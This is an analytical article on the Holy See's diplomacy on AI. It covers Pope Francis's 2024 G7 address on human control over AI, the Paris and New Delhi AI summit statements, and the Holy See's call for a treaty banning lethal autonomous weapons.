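# The Holy See at international AI summits and in multilateral AI governance

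## The Holy See's diplomatic standing and Pope Francis's address to the G7, June 2024

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, headed by the pope. It has diplomatic relations with states and signs treaties in its own name, but it has no military or commercial power. Since 2024 its representatives have argued at the G7, the international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) and the United Nations that human dignity requires human control over AI.

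Vatican City State, the small territory in Rome under the pope's sovereignty, is a separate legal entity from the Holy See. Italy and the Holy See created it by treaty in 1929, and it sometimes sends its own delegation to international meetings. The Holy See is far older, and it exchanged ambassadors with other governments between 1870 and 1929, when it governed no territory.

The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the United Nations since April 1964. A 2004 General Assembly resolution, reproduced in the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*, lists its rights. Its delegates may join the general debate, speak on any agenda item after the last member state, reply to other speakers and circulate documents. They may not vote in the Assembly or put forward candidates, and they may co-sponsor a draft resolution only if it refers to the Holy See, which a resolution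 on AI is unlikely to do. The Holy See has more standing elsewhere, as a full member of the International Atomic Energy Agency and a party to the Geneva Conventions and the main disarmament treaties.

The pope and two of his officials speak for the Holy See. The Secretary of State, Cardinal Pietro Parolin in these years, is the pope's chief minister, and the Secretary for Relations with States, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, is in effect the foreign minister. Permanent observers in New York and Geneva deliver most of the routine statements.

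In Catholic teaching, human dignity is the worth that every person has by being human. People do not earn it through achievement, and they keep it even if they fall ill, commit crimes or lose abilities.

### The address in Apulia

Italy chaired the Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies in 2024, and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni invited Pope Francis to the leaders' summit at Borgo Egnazia, in Apulia. According to White (2024), the Vatican correspondent of the *National Catholic Reporter*, Meloni hoped that the leaders would benefit from the Vatican's ethical work on AI. Francis spoke on 14 June, becoming the first pope to address a G7 summit. The session also included the leaders of ten invited countries, among them India, Brazil and Kenya.

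Francis told the G7 leaders that he had a long version and a short one, and that he would read only the short one. Speakers had limited time, and the full text entered the official record, according to Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024). The Holy See Press Office's *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024) includes the long version and a transcript of the short one, and the two differ greatly. Francis skipped the whole explanation of how AI works, along with the examples of judges and students that much of the press picked up. White reported those examples as part of the speech, as did Tulloch's *Pope to G7*, for the Vatican's own news service. Francis also made an impromptu recommendation of *Lord of the World*, an English novel of the early 1900s about a future without politics, in which everything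 has become uniform.

### Choosing and deciding

The address centres on a distinction between choosing and deciding. Francis argued that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. For example, a loan program might refuse every applicant below a set income, or it might refuse applicants who statistically resemble past defaulters.

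Human beings choose too, but they can also decide. In the full text, published in English in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), Francis describes a decision as more strategic than a choice and writes that it "demands a practical evaluation". He connects it with what Greek philosophers called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is roughly the ability to see what to do in a particular situation when no rule settles it.

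He concluded from this that decisions must always stay with humans, even when they are urgent or dramatic. He said that people who lost the power to decide about themselves and their lives would face "a future without hope". Governments, he argued, must therefore secure a space for human control over the choices that AI programs make, because human dignity depends on it. The English translation has "proper" control, but the Italian word is *significativo*, "meaningful", the adjective diplomats use in the debate on autonomous weapons.

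Even if people can decide and machines can only choose, it does not follow that people must do the deciding. The argument needs a further premise. One possible premise is that machines would handle such matters badly because they lack practical wisdom. Another is that people are owed a human decision on certain matters, however well a machine would do. Francis's text has traces of both ideas and does not separate them. The version he read aloud leans towards the first. He said that human beings are able to decide in their hearts, then went straight to the conclusion with the words "for this reason". He had cut the lines on practical wisdom that explained what machines lack.

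### The prisoner and the risk score

In a part of his address that he did not read aloud, Francis discussed software that some judges use when considering whether a prisoner may serve a sentence in home confinement. The program predicts how likely the prisoner is to commit the same crime again, using the type of offence, behaviour in prison, psychological assessments and private data such as ethnic origin, education and credit rating. Francis objected that these categories may carry prejudice, so that a prisoner's ethnicity, or a parking fine left unpaid years ago, affects the outcome. He also objected that a machine cannot take into account that human beings keep developing and can surprise us. He warned that the practice "sometimes risks de facto delegating to a machine the last word" on a person's future.

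Better software could address much of the complaint about prejudice. Developers can remove ethnic origin and credit rating, although other data may act as proxies for them, and they can test the results for bias. The complaint about surprise is weaker because a probability already allows for surprises. If a program accurately gives each of ten prisoners a 70 percent chance of reoffending, about three of them will not reoffend. The forecast doesn't identify those three, but the judge does not know who they are either. Judges also generalise from a prisoner's record, and their own prejudices are harder to inspect than a table of data.

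The warning about the last word would apply even if the program predicted better than every judge. If the court keeps all ten in prison, three of them stay there because of what people who resemble them tend to do. A judge who imposes that on someone can listen to him, give him reasons and change her mind, and a higher court can make her answer for a mistake. Nobody can hold a score to account in that way, so on this reading the prisoner is entitled to a decision by a person who is answerable for it, however good the software becomes. The words "de facto" extend the warning to a judge who signs whatever the program recommends, since she keeps the power to decide only formally.

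Francis did not discuss a drawback of leaving the decision to a judge. If the program is more accurate, a judge who overrules it will tend to hold more harmless people or release more dangerous ones. Anyone who thinks that prisoners and the public are owed the most accurate decision available will prefer the program. The text does not forbid judges from treating the score as advice, which would reduce the conflict, but when a judge disagrees with the score, the decision can follow only one of them.

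Only a claim about what people are owed can support the word "always", because an argument that machines are incapable of something holds only while they remain incapable of it. Francis's sentence on weapons, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," would still apply if machines improved, since it does not say that the machine would choose badly.

### Whether generative AI is generative

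Another passage that Francis did not read aloud shows how quickly a claim about what AI cannot do can go out of date. He wrote that so-called generative AI is not really generative, and that it searches big data for information, repeats what it finds in an appealing form, and develops no new analyses or concepts. This description of the mechanism was loose even in 2024, because a language model does not have to look anything up. It computes its text piece by piece from numerical weights fixed in training.

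Francis's claim that such systems produce no new analyses is now wrong. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". By July the AI model Fable had helped to produce a counterexample, in three or more dimensions, to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao (July 2026), in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", called it extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Both problems were open, so the models cannot have been repeating these results. Even if they recombined known techniques, as most mathematicians do, the analyses were new.

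His conclusions about prisoners and weapons do not depend on this claim. The new results also do not show that a machine has practical wisdom, because mathematical questions are exact and a proof is either right or wrong, unlike a decision about home confinement. The worry about students still holds, though for a different reason, since a pupil who hands in a machine's essay has skipped the thinking however good the essay is. But Francis's warning that generative AI merely consolidates existing content, errors included, no longer follows from the nature of the technology and now has to be tested for each system.

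### The technocratic paradigm

Francis did read aloud a broader criticism, that AI may limit our view of the world to what fits into numbers and preset categories, exclude other forms of truth, and impose uniform models of society and culture. He feared that this would make room for the "technocratic paradigm", his term since the encyclical *Laudato si'* (2015) for the habit of treating nature and people chiefly as material for technical control. (He said "democratic" by mistake, and the transcriber noted the slip.) The risk score is a small example, because the calculation omits anything about the prisoner that fits no category.

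This criticism is in tension with the opening of the speech, where Francis called AI above all a tool, whose benefits or harms depend on its use. Later he insisted, twice in a row, that no innovation is neutral. He reconciled the two claims by discussing power. A technology enables some people to act and prevents others from acting, and it carries the worldview of those who made it, so its makers have already decided a lot before anyone uses it. Users' good intentions are therefore not enough, which is why he ended by placing the responsibility on politics.

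### Is dignity too vague to yield rules?

All of this depends on the concept of dignity, and philosophers disagree about how useful that concept is. In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in the *British Medical Journal* that dignity is a useless concept, which medical ethics could drop without losing any content. *Dignity as recognition respect* quotes her claim that dignity "means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy". *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020) reviews the many replies to Macklin. Applied to AI, her objection would be that a government can endorse human dignity and then permit whatever it likes.

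One reply, in *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct*, is that dignity is more than autonomy. If it were only autonomy, a person who freely agreed to become a slave would suffer no offence against dignity, and few people believe that. The article concedes that "intrinsic value" could replace "dignity" without losing anything.

Macklin's substitution of "autonomy" for "dignity" works where Francis feared that people would lose the power to decide about their own lives, but not where he objected to weapons that choose whom to kill. A person shot by a soldier loses as much autonomy as one selected and killed by a machine, so any further wrong in the machine's killing must be of another kind. Francis gave the point only one sentence, and a critic can fairly answer that nobody has yet explained what that wrong is.

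The Catholic concept of dignity also creates a difficulty for Francis's argument. *Dignity as recognition respect* discusses the view of the philosopher Suzy Killmister, who ties dignity to the capacity to uphold one's own principles and so does not ascribe it to infants. Catholic teaching is incompatible with this view. But if dignity requires no ability, it cannot consist in the ability to decide, and human control must protect something else as well. Most plausibly, it protects every person's claim to have their fate decided by someone able to recognise them as a person, even if they can decide nothing for themselves.

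Francis also addressed disagreement about values. He said that people may fail to agree on a single hierarchy of values and still find shared principles for resolving conflicts. His model was the Rome Call for AI Ethics. According to the Rome Call's *The call*, the Pontifical Academy for Life (a Vatican body), Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry signed it in February 2020. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Francis called this kind of ethical moderation of algorithms "algor-ethics".

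The Rome Call is decent evidence that very different parties can agree on a text. Leaders from eleven world religions committed to it in Hiroshima a month after the summit, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), and the chipmaker Qualcomm and the software company Salesforce have since been announced as signatories. The Call is weaker evidence against Macklin, because vague wording makes agreement easier. The reliability principle, for example, only requires that AI be reliable. The accountability principle has some content, because it requires that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does, which would bear directly on the prisoner's case.

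Church officials have differed over how much ethical codes for AI can achieve. In May 2026 Bishop Antonio Staglianò, president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, called them beautiful but asked who had abided by them, according to USCCB's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026). A week later Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, found "very strong confirmation" of the Rome Call in the current debate, according to Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026).

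A better answer to the charge of vagueness is that dignity was never meant to produce rules by itself. Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, described Catholic social doctrine in his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), as a body of principles, criteria for judgment and guidelines for action. On this view, dignity is a starting point, and someone still has to work out what laws should follow from it.

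### What Francis asked for and what the G7 wrote

Francis's one specific request was that the leaders rethink the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, and ban their use, beginning with a concrete commitment to more human control. He named no legal instrument, and the Holy See has argued for a weapons treaty at the United Nations. He also asked more generally for urgent political action, or "healthy politics", to create the conditions for good use of AI. He did not propose a regulator, a rule for courts or a general AI treaty, although, as White noted, his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace had called for such a treaty.

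The leaders adopted their communiqué on the day he spoke. Side by side, the two texts compare as follows.

| Subject | Francis's full text | G7 leaders' communiqué |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons; start with more human control | A framework for "responsible" military AI that complies with international law; no ban |
| Courts | Warning against leaving a machine the last word on a prisoner | AI "must not interfere" with judges' decision-making power |
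| Developers | Shared principles, on the model of the Rome Call | A code of conduct, with a reporting framework that organisations join voluntarily |
| Human dignity | The reason for human control over AI | A general commitment in the preamble, with no link to AI |

On weapons, the G7 communiqué clearly differs from Francis's address. Its paragraph on military AI does not mention human control. In it, the leaders encouraged more states to endorse two existing non-binding texts on responsible military use, the Political Declaration and the REAIM Call to Action.

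The sentence on judges is the closest match to Francis's address and among the most firmly worded in the AI section, but it would be rash to credit him with it. The leaders tied it to a new G7 group on justice matters, officials normally negotiate such texts well before a summit, and Francis had not read his example about judges aloud.

The G7 leaders thanked Francis for his contribution in the preamble to the communiqué, and his intervention "enriched and steered the discussion", according to the G7 (2024) summary of the session with invited countries. The rest of that summary's passage on AI concerns productivity, jobs, skills and digital divides. In it the leaders called for "human-centric" and ethical AI, language that Francis could have endorsed, but they did not mention the weapons he had asked them to ban. They were still using the word "human-centric" a year later, when they issued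 a statement titled "AI for Prosperity" and promised to "power AI now and into the future" (G7, 2025).

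## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 and the New Delhi summit that followed

Britain hosted the first in a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026, and Switzerland is due to host the next in Geneva in 2027. The Bletchley meeting was about safety, whereas the French organisers wanted "solutions and standards for more sustainable AI" in the public interest, according to France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit*.

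### Who went to Paris

The Holy See sent its foreign minister, Archbishop Gallagher, to the Paris summit with Bishop Paul Tighe, secretary of the Vatican's Dicastery (department) for Culture and Education. Both names come from *Pope* (2025), a Catholic News Service report published by the National Catholic Reporter.

Accounts conflict over whether Gallagher or Tighe spoke on 10 February in a panel discussion called "Harnessing AI for the Future of Work". The National Catholic Register's *Pope Francis to Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) names Gallagher as a guest speaker. The Catholic News Service report includes a photograph of the panel, supplied by the French foreign ministry, with a caption that identifies the man at the far right as Tighe. The photograph is better evidence, so Tighe was probably on the panel, but Gallagher may also have spoken.

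### The message to Macron

Pope Francis did not attend the Paris summit, but he addressed a message to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who chaired the summit with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. *Message of the Holy Father Francis* (Pope Francis, 2025) is dated 7 February, and the Vatican released it on 11 February, the summit's second and last day.

Francis began by repeating that governments must secure a space for "proper human control" over the choices AI programs make, as he had told the G7 leaders, including Macron, eight months earlier. The French version, *Message de Sa Sainteté le Pape François au Président de la République* (2025), has *contrôle significatif*, but the English translation again lost the word "meaningful". Without such control, Francis wrote, AI could show its "fearsome" side and threaten human dignity. He did not say who must exercise this control,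 over which choices or at what stage.

Pope Francis had said in Apulia that human beings decide in their hearts. In his message to the Paris summit, he developed this idea, drawing on his October 2024 encyclical *Dilexit nos* and on the philosopher Blaise Pascal. He wrote that people can use algorithms to manipulate and mislead, but that the heart, which he defined as the seat of our deepest and most authentic sentiments, "can never deceive". He also asked the participants to take as a given the French philosopher Jacques Maritain's principle that love is worth more than intelligence.

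The passage on the heart is a weak argument for human control. Racial prejudice has led many judges to feel sincerely that a defendant looked guilty. Francis could answer that such feelings are not authentic, but then the claim that the heart never deceives is true only by definition, and a judge still cannot tell in advance which of her feelings to trust. Maritain's line is more durable because it would hold however intelligent machines became. But it concerns what people should value, and a delegate could not derive from it a rule about who approves a loan.

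Francis made his practical requests later in the message. Quoting his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, he wanted debates on regulation to take account of "the poor, the powerless" and others who often go unheard. He hoped that the summit would work to create a public-interest platform on AI, so that every nation could use the technology for its development, to fight poverty, and to protect its local cultures and languages. He argued that every people could contribute to the data that AI uses only if this happened. His point is technically sound, because language models learn from existing text and tend to do worse in languages that have little of it.

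He said scientists could use AI to find ways of protecting the environment but should not overlook how much energy its infrastructure consumes. He also proposed that later summits look more closely at the social effects of AI on human relationships, information and education.

Francis did not ask for a treaty or mention weapons in his message to the summit, though he had called for a treaty in the World Day of Peace message he quoted and had raised weapons at the G7. He probably left them out because the summit dealt only with civilian AI and he was writing to congratulate a host. Someone who read only this message would not learn that the Holy See wanted binding rules.

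### What Francis took from *Antiqua et nova*

Ten days before the date on the message, Tighe's department and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith published *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a long doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence written mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. Francis recommended the note to the summit as a discussion of several issues on the agenda and others that particularly concerned him. His three subjects for later summits match sections of the note.

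*Antiqua et Nova* argues that no AI application can experience empathy, which it describes as involving the body and a grasp of another person's life. It warns that children who grow used to chatbots may come to see teachers as mere dispensers of information, and it objects that many educational programs supply answers instead of prompting students to find them. It calls for careful regulation of AI-generated fake media, because people who have to doubt everything they see and hear stop trusting one another. The note also says more about the environment than the message does. It covers water use and carbon emissions as well as energy, and it criticizes the term "the cloud" for making physical machines and cables sound immaterial.

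*Antiqua et Nova* is much more definite than Francis's message to the Paris summit about what human control requires. It says that human decision-makers should bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI, with accountability at every stage, and that regulatory frameworks should keep all legal entities answerable for the AI they use. It also says that decisions about a patient's treatment must always stay with a person. This fits the reading of the G7 address in which people are owed a decision by someone who can answer for it. *Antiqua et Nova* adds a second reason for concern about control, unrelated to what any individual is owed. As models learn more independently, people may become less able to keep them serving human purposes.

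*Antiqua et Nova* also does not repeat Francis's June 2024 claim that generative AI produces nothing new. It says such systems can "even suggest novel solutions" that their programmers did not anticipate. It instead bases the difference between people and machines on the body, relationships and moral conscience. That position is easier to defend, although the statement that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment leaves open what later systems might do.

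The note has a section on warfare, and Francis used none of it in Paris.

### The joint statement

The summit ended with a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), which creates no legal duties. The statement is close to Francis's message on several practical subjects, but not on the principle he began with.

| Subject | Francis's message | Joint statement |
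|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Hope that the summit would work for a platform | Launch of a platform and incubator by founding members |
| Energy | Environmental uses of AI, but also its high consumption | First discussion of the subject at a summit; an observatory with the International Energy Agency |
| Poorer countries | A voice in regulation; AI as a means against poverty | Narrower digital divides; help with building AI capacity |
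| Languages | Protection of local languages and cultures; data from every people | "Linguistic diversity", as one item in a list |
| Information | A subject for later summits | Further work on risks to information integrity |
| Human control | Needed to keep AI from threatening dignity | No mention |
| Human dignity | What AI could threaten | No mention; AI should be "human rights based" and "human-centric" |

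A commitment to "human-centric" AI is a poor substitute for a requirement of human control. A hospital could fairly call a program human-centric if it allocated beds in a way that saved more patients, even if no doctor reviewed its decisions. This would conflict with *Antiqua et nova*, but not necessarily with the Paris statement.

A footnote in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the statement to civil applications, in line with earlier summits, so a request about weapons would have been outside its scope. The Vatican is not among the nine founding members of the public-interest platform, which another footnote lists as Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India.

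The similarities are not evidence that Francis's message influenced the text, because an earlier draft already included the platform, the energy discussion, linguistic diversity and information integrity. The secretariat of the Council of the EU sent that draft, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), to member governments on 7 February, the date on the message and four days before the message was released. The draft was itself a revision, so at least one earlier version existed.

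After that draft, the negotiators filled in the number of participating countries, added footnotes and weakened a sentence on governance. They replaced a statement that the participants were working towards a map of existing AI governance with one that they took note of discussions in other forums. They added nothing about human control or dignity. Vatican diplomats may have pressed for some of these points before 7 February. But Francis referred to what the summit was considering, so he evidently knew about it, and the simplest explanation is that he endorsed the parts of the agenda he liked.

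### Who signed

The Vatican signed the statement. It is number 58 on the official list in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) and on the Canadian government's copy. It appears on both lists as "Vatican" rather than "Holy See".

The correct total is 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Some outlets reported 61 countries, including Computer Weekly in *AI Action Summit*, while *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, gives 61 "countries and regional blocs". The French presidency caused some of the confusion. Newspapers attributed both numbers to it, and its first English release had 73 entries, 15 of them organisations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face. The other 58 entries covered only 57 countries because Estonia appeared twice. The corrected list replaces the duplicate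 with Cambodia, which had been omitted.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

A British government spokesperson told *The Guardian* that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the text, and Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. The prime minister's spokesperson said that Britain would only ever sign what was in its national interest, Reuters reported.

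The United States gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign the summit statement. Most accounts point to Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February, in which he warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off and said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The speech is a plausible explanation, though not an official one, and the statement itself contains very few binding requirements for companies.

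Vance told the summit that AI "will never replace human beings" and would make them more productive. *Antiqua et nova* had been less optimistic about AI's effect on work. It said that AI was already eliminating the need for some jobs, and that it could deskill workers and subject them to automated surveillance. It also said that AI should assist human judgment, not replace it.

The statement was weak on governance by Francis's standard too, because it omitted the Vatican's main demand, the human control he had called urgent. The Vatican accepted the text anyway, although Britain treated its gaps as a reason not to sign.

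### New Delhi, February 2026

A year later the formal positions had reversed. The United States and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, while the Holy See is not on the list of endorsers, either under that name or as the Vatican. The list, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the declaration, consists of 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

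The Holy See's absence from the Indian list does not necessarily mean that it refused to sign. Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand and Uruguay also signed in Paris but are missing from the list. Nigeria had been a founding member of the Paris platform for public-interest AI, so it was hardly opposed to the whole effort. The list does not show whether a government objected to the text, sent nobody to the summit or failed to reply in time, and any of these could be true of the Holy See.

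The declaration relies on voluntary measures throughout. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, compared with once in the Paris statement, and each of its seven themes includes at least one voluntary scheme. The theme of access to AI includes a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which the endorsers describe as "voluntary and non-binding". The theme of security includes "industry-led voluntary measures" and a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can adapt. In most cases the endorsers only "take note" of the scheme, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging a document without necessarily approving it, so they did not commit themselves even to these optional schemes.

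The Paris statement was no more binding than the New Delhi declaration, so part of the difference between them is labelling, but the New Delhi declaration also left out some of the substance. The Paris signatories had referred to human rights and reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. None of these appears in the New Delhi text, whose endorsers instead stressed respect for national sovereignty and national laws. Britain, which had complained in Paris of too little clarity on global governance, endorsed the New Delhi declaration even though it was less clear on the subject.

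Some of what Francis had asked for in Paris appears in the New Delhi text, which has passages on energy-efficient AI and affordable access for all countries, and supports "locally relevant innovation". It contains nothing on human dignity or human control, and uses the word "meaningful" only before "connectivity" and "skilling". Of his three subjects for later summits, it covers education, mainly as workforce training and AI literacy, but not human relationships or false information.

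## The call for a treaty on autonomous weapons

The Paris summit covered only civilian AI, so the Holy See has worked through the United Nations to pursue the weapons ban that Francis requested at the G7. Most negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as land mines through separate protocols.

The convention has 128 states parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The Holy See has been a party, not an observer, since July 1997. The parties decide by consensus, so the Holy See could in principle block a decision as easily as Russia could, but it can't use that power to bring about the new treaty it wants. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has done the detailed work, but it can only draft and recommend.

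The UN General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions on weapons do not bind states, and the Holy See has no vote there. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a second in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 its disarmament committee, which includes every member state, approved a third by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but joined Russia in opposing this one.

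### The Holy See's position since 2013

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, raised the subject of autonomous weapons at the convention's annual meeting in November 2013, before the parties had held any talks devoted to it. He discussed the weapons together with drones, which he thought had much the same humanitarian implications (Tomasi, 2013, *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi*). According to Vatican Radio (2015), he told an expert meeting in April 2015 that it would be wise to prohibit lethal robotic weapons that humans cannot effectively control. A year later his mission submitted a working paper supporting prohibition (collected in Caritas in Veritate Foundation, 2021).

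Catholic News Agency reported that Tomasi's successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, urged the parties to ban autonomous weapons as they had banned others. They had a good precedent in their 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which came before any army had used such lasers in war. But by December 2021 the Holy See was expressing disappointment at the expert group's minimal progress towards negotiations, according to *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021). The Holy See also proposed an international organisation for AI that year.

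According to Catholic News Agency, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's current representative in Geneva, asked in August 2024 for a binding instrument and an immediate moratorium on development and use until states agreed on one. He complained that battlefields were becoming testing grounds for these weapons. The Holy See also backed the UN Secretary-General's target of a treaty by 2026, and in October 2025 urged all member states to support it (Holy See, 2025).

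### The Security Council, September 2025

Archbishop Gallagher took the same request to the Security Council on 25 September 2025, in an open debate on AI convened by South Korea. In the text published by the Holy See (2025), he began with AI's potential to advance development, peace and human rights. He then called for an immediate moratorium on the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and for a binding treaty to keep "meaningful human control" over who lives and who dies. The English text included "meaningful", which the English translations of Francis's messages had omitted.

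Gallagher's reason was that such weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgment. He cited the section on warfare in *Antiqua et nova*. He did not define "meaningful" control or explain how anyone would verify a moratorium. Verification would be difficult because a drone that waits for an operator's approval may differ from one that does not by a few lines of software.

He also warned of a new arms race involving AI in space systems and missile defence, with a greater danger of miscalculation. He called nuclear deterrence fragile and morally troubling, and said that bringing AI into nuclear command and control adds unknown risks. If a program misreads sensor data as an incoming attack, officers have only minutes to question the warning, and they may have learned to trust the program because it is usually right. A human can therefore make the final decision and still have little real control.

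Gallagher made no separate request on nuclear command, although countries may find it easier to agree on that subject. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Holy See returned to AI-driven military systems at the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, BusinessDay reported. In July 2026 a three-day Vatican summit ended with a declaration on limits for AI and nuclear arms, according to Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* (2026). The declaration does not commit any government because it was signed by experts.

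### The Conference on Disarmament and the Pentagon

In late February 2026 Monsignor Daniel Pacho, the Vatican's undersecretary for multilateral affairs, addressed the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva that the Holy See attends as an observer. He renewed the call for a moratorium, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). Pacho said humanity was at "a critical juncture" and lamented that force was replacing dialogue in diplomacy. *Holy See* (Watkins, 2026) reported that he also opposed the militarisation of outer space.

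A month earlier, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth had sent all branches of the armed forces a memo on the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy. He wrote that the military must "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy into military planning", tactics and experimentation. Crux reported that the policy includes developing autonomous weapons, and that companies reluctant to cooperate had already faced threats of backlash.

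The two positions conflict most directly over timing, because the Holy See wants states to stop developing these weapons until they agree on rules, while the Pentagon wants to learn by experimenting now. In his sentence, Hegseth does not call for machines that choose whom to kill, since autonomy in planning could also mean routing supply trucks. But a moratorium on development would halt some of the experiments he wants.

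India took a third position at the same session. Its foreign secretary stressed responsible use of military AI and a national framework for evaluating it, according to News On AIR's *Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri stresses India's commitment to responsible use* (2026). Under a national framework, each government judges its own weapons.

### The moral argument

The Holy See argues that only someone who can answer for a killing may decide to kill. Balestrero told the expert group in 2024 that autonomous weapons can never be "morally responsible entities", according to *Holy See*, published by the Catholic bishops of England and Wales. Word on Fire's *Autonomous weapon* explains that he used Francis's distinction from the G7 between choices, which machines can make, and decisions, which only people can make. If a weapon selects and attacks a person without a further human decision, nobody who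 can answer for that death has decided on it.

Opponents of a treaty mostly accept that machines cannot be responsible. In 2019 the convention's parties, including the United States and Russia, endorsed guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility because accountability cannot pass to machines. Opponents and supporters disagree over whether the commander who launches the weapon has already made the decision to use force.

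Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for an hour and attack anyone it classifies as an enemy fighter. She has chosen the valley, the hour and the criteria, and a court martial can try her if she chose recklessly. She does not know who will die, but neither does a gunner who shells a trench. On this view, the drone is a weapon like any other, and she is responsible for using it.

The Holy See's best answer is that a drone, unlike an artillery shell, sorts people. It applies criteria to a particular man and kills him based on a result nobody has checked, much as a court might let a risk score decide a prisoner's fate. In a paper for the convention's November 2026 review conference, the Holy See wrote that moral judgment "involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing others as people", according to Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026).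 This begins to explain why being killed by a machine is worse than being killed by a soldier, something Francis's G7 address did not explain. The explanation is incomplete, because an artillery gunner does not recognise the people in a trench as people either, and the Holy See is not asking states to ban artillery.

The paper also objects that delegating lethal decisions separates those who make them from the "human cost of conflicts". Pope Leo made a related point in December 2025, warning that political and military leaders were increasingly avoiding responsibility (Payne, 2026, *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*). Distance from the victims is a reasonable worry, but it applies equally to a drone pilot on another continent, so it supports limits on remote warfare in general and gives no special reason to ban autonomous weapons.

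### The legal argument

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule known as proportionality. The legal argument against autonomous weapons is that machines cannot apply these rules reliably.

This argument depends on how well the machines perform, so better machines would weaken it. Software may learn to tell a tank from a bus more reliably than a tired soldier can. It is harder to recognize that a farmer carrying a rifle is a civilian, or that a fighter is trying to surrender. Judging proportionality is harder still, because no formula determines how many civilian lives a hill or a bridge is worth.

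The Holy See often merges the two arguments. Its delegate told the UN Disarmament Commission that the weapons can never be "morally responsible subjects capable of complying with international humanitarian law" (*Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies*). In the 2026 paper, it argued that distinction and proportionality require uniquely human virtues, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). But the law places its duties on the people who plan and carry out an attack, so a weapon such as a shell can be used lawfully even though it does not itself comply with the law.

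The Martens clause is an old provision under which the "dictates of public conscience" protect people in war where treaties have no specific rule. In a 2024 statement, the Holy See described growing public concern about AI weapons as a "conscience publique" that states cannot ignore. If that concern has legal weight under the clause, the moral argument against these weapons already has some place in existing law. Lawyers disagree about how much the clause can prohibit by itself, which is a reason to want a treaty.

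### The replies to a treaty

Russia has long held that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. This answers the legal argument for a treaty, because the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to act proportionately already apply to every weapon, but it only partly answers the moral argument. Existing law can hold a commander responsible for a drone strike, but it does not clearly require a person to decide on each target, and a strike that kills only enemy fighters may be lawful without such a decision. People who think morality requires a human decision will want a new rule.

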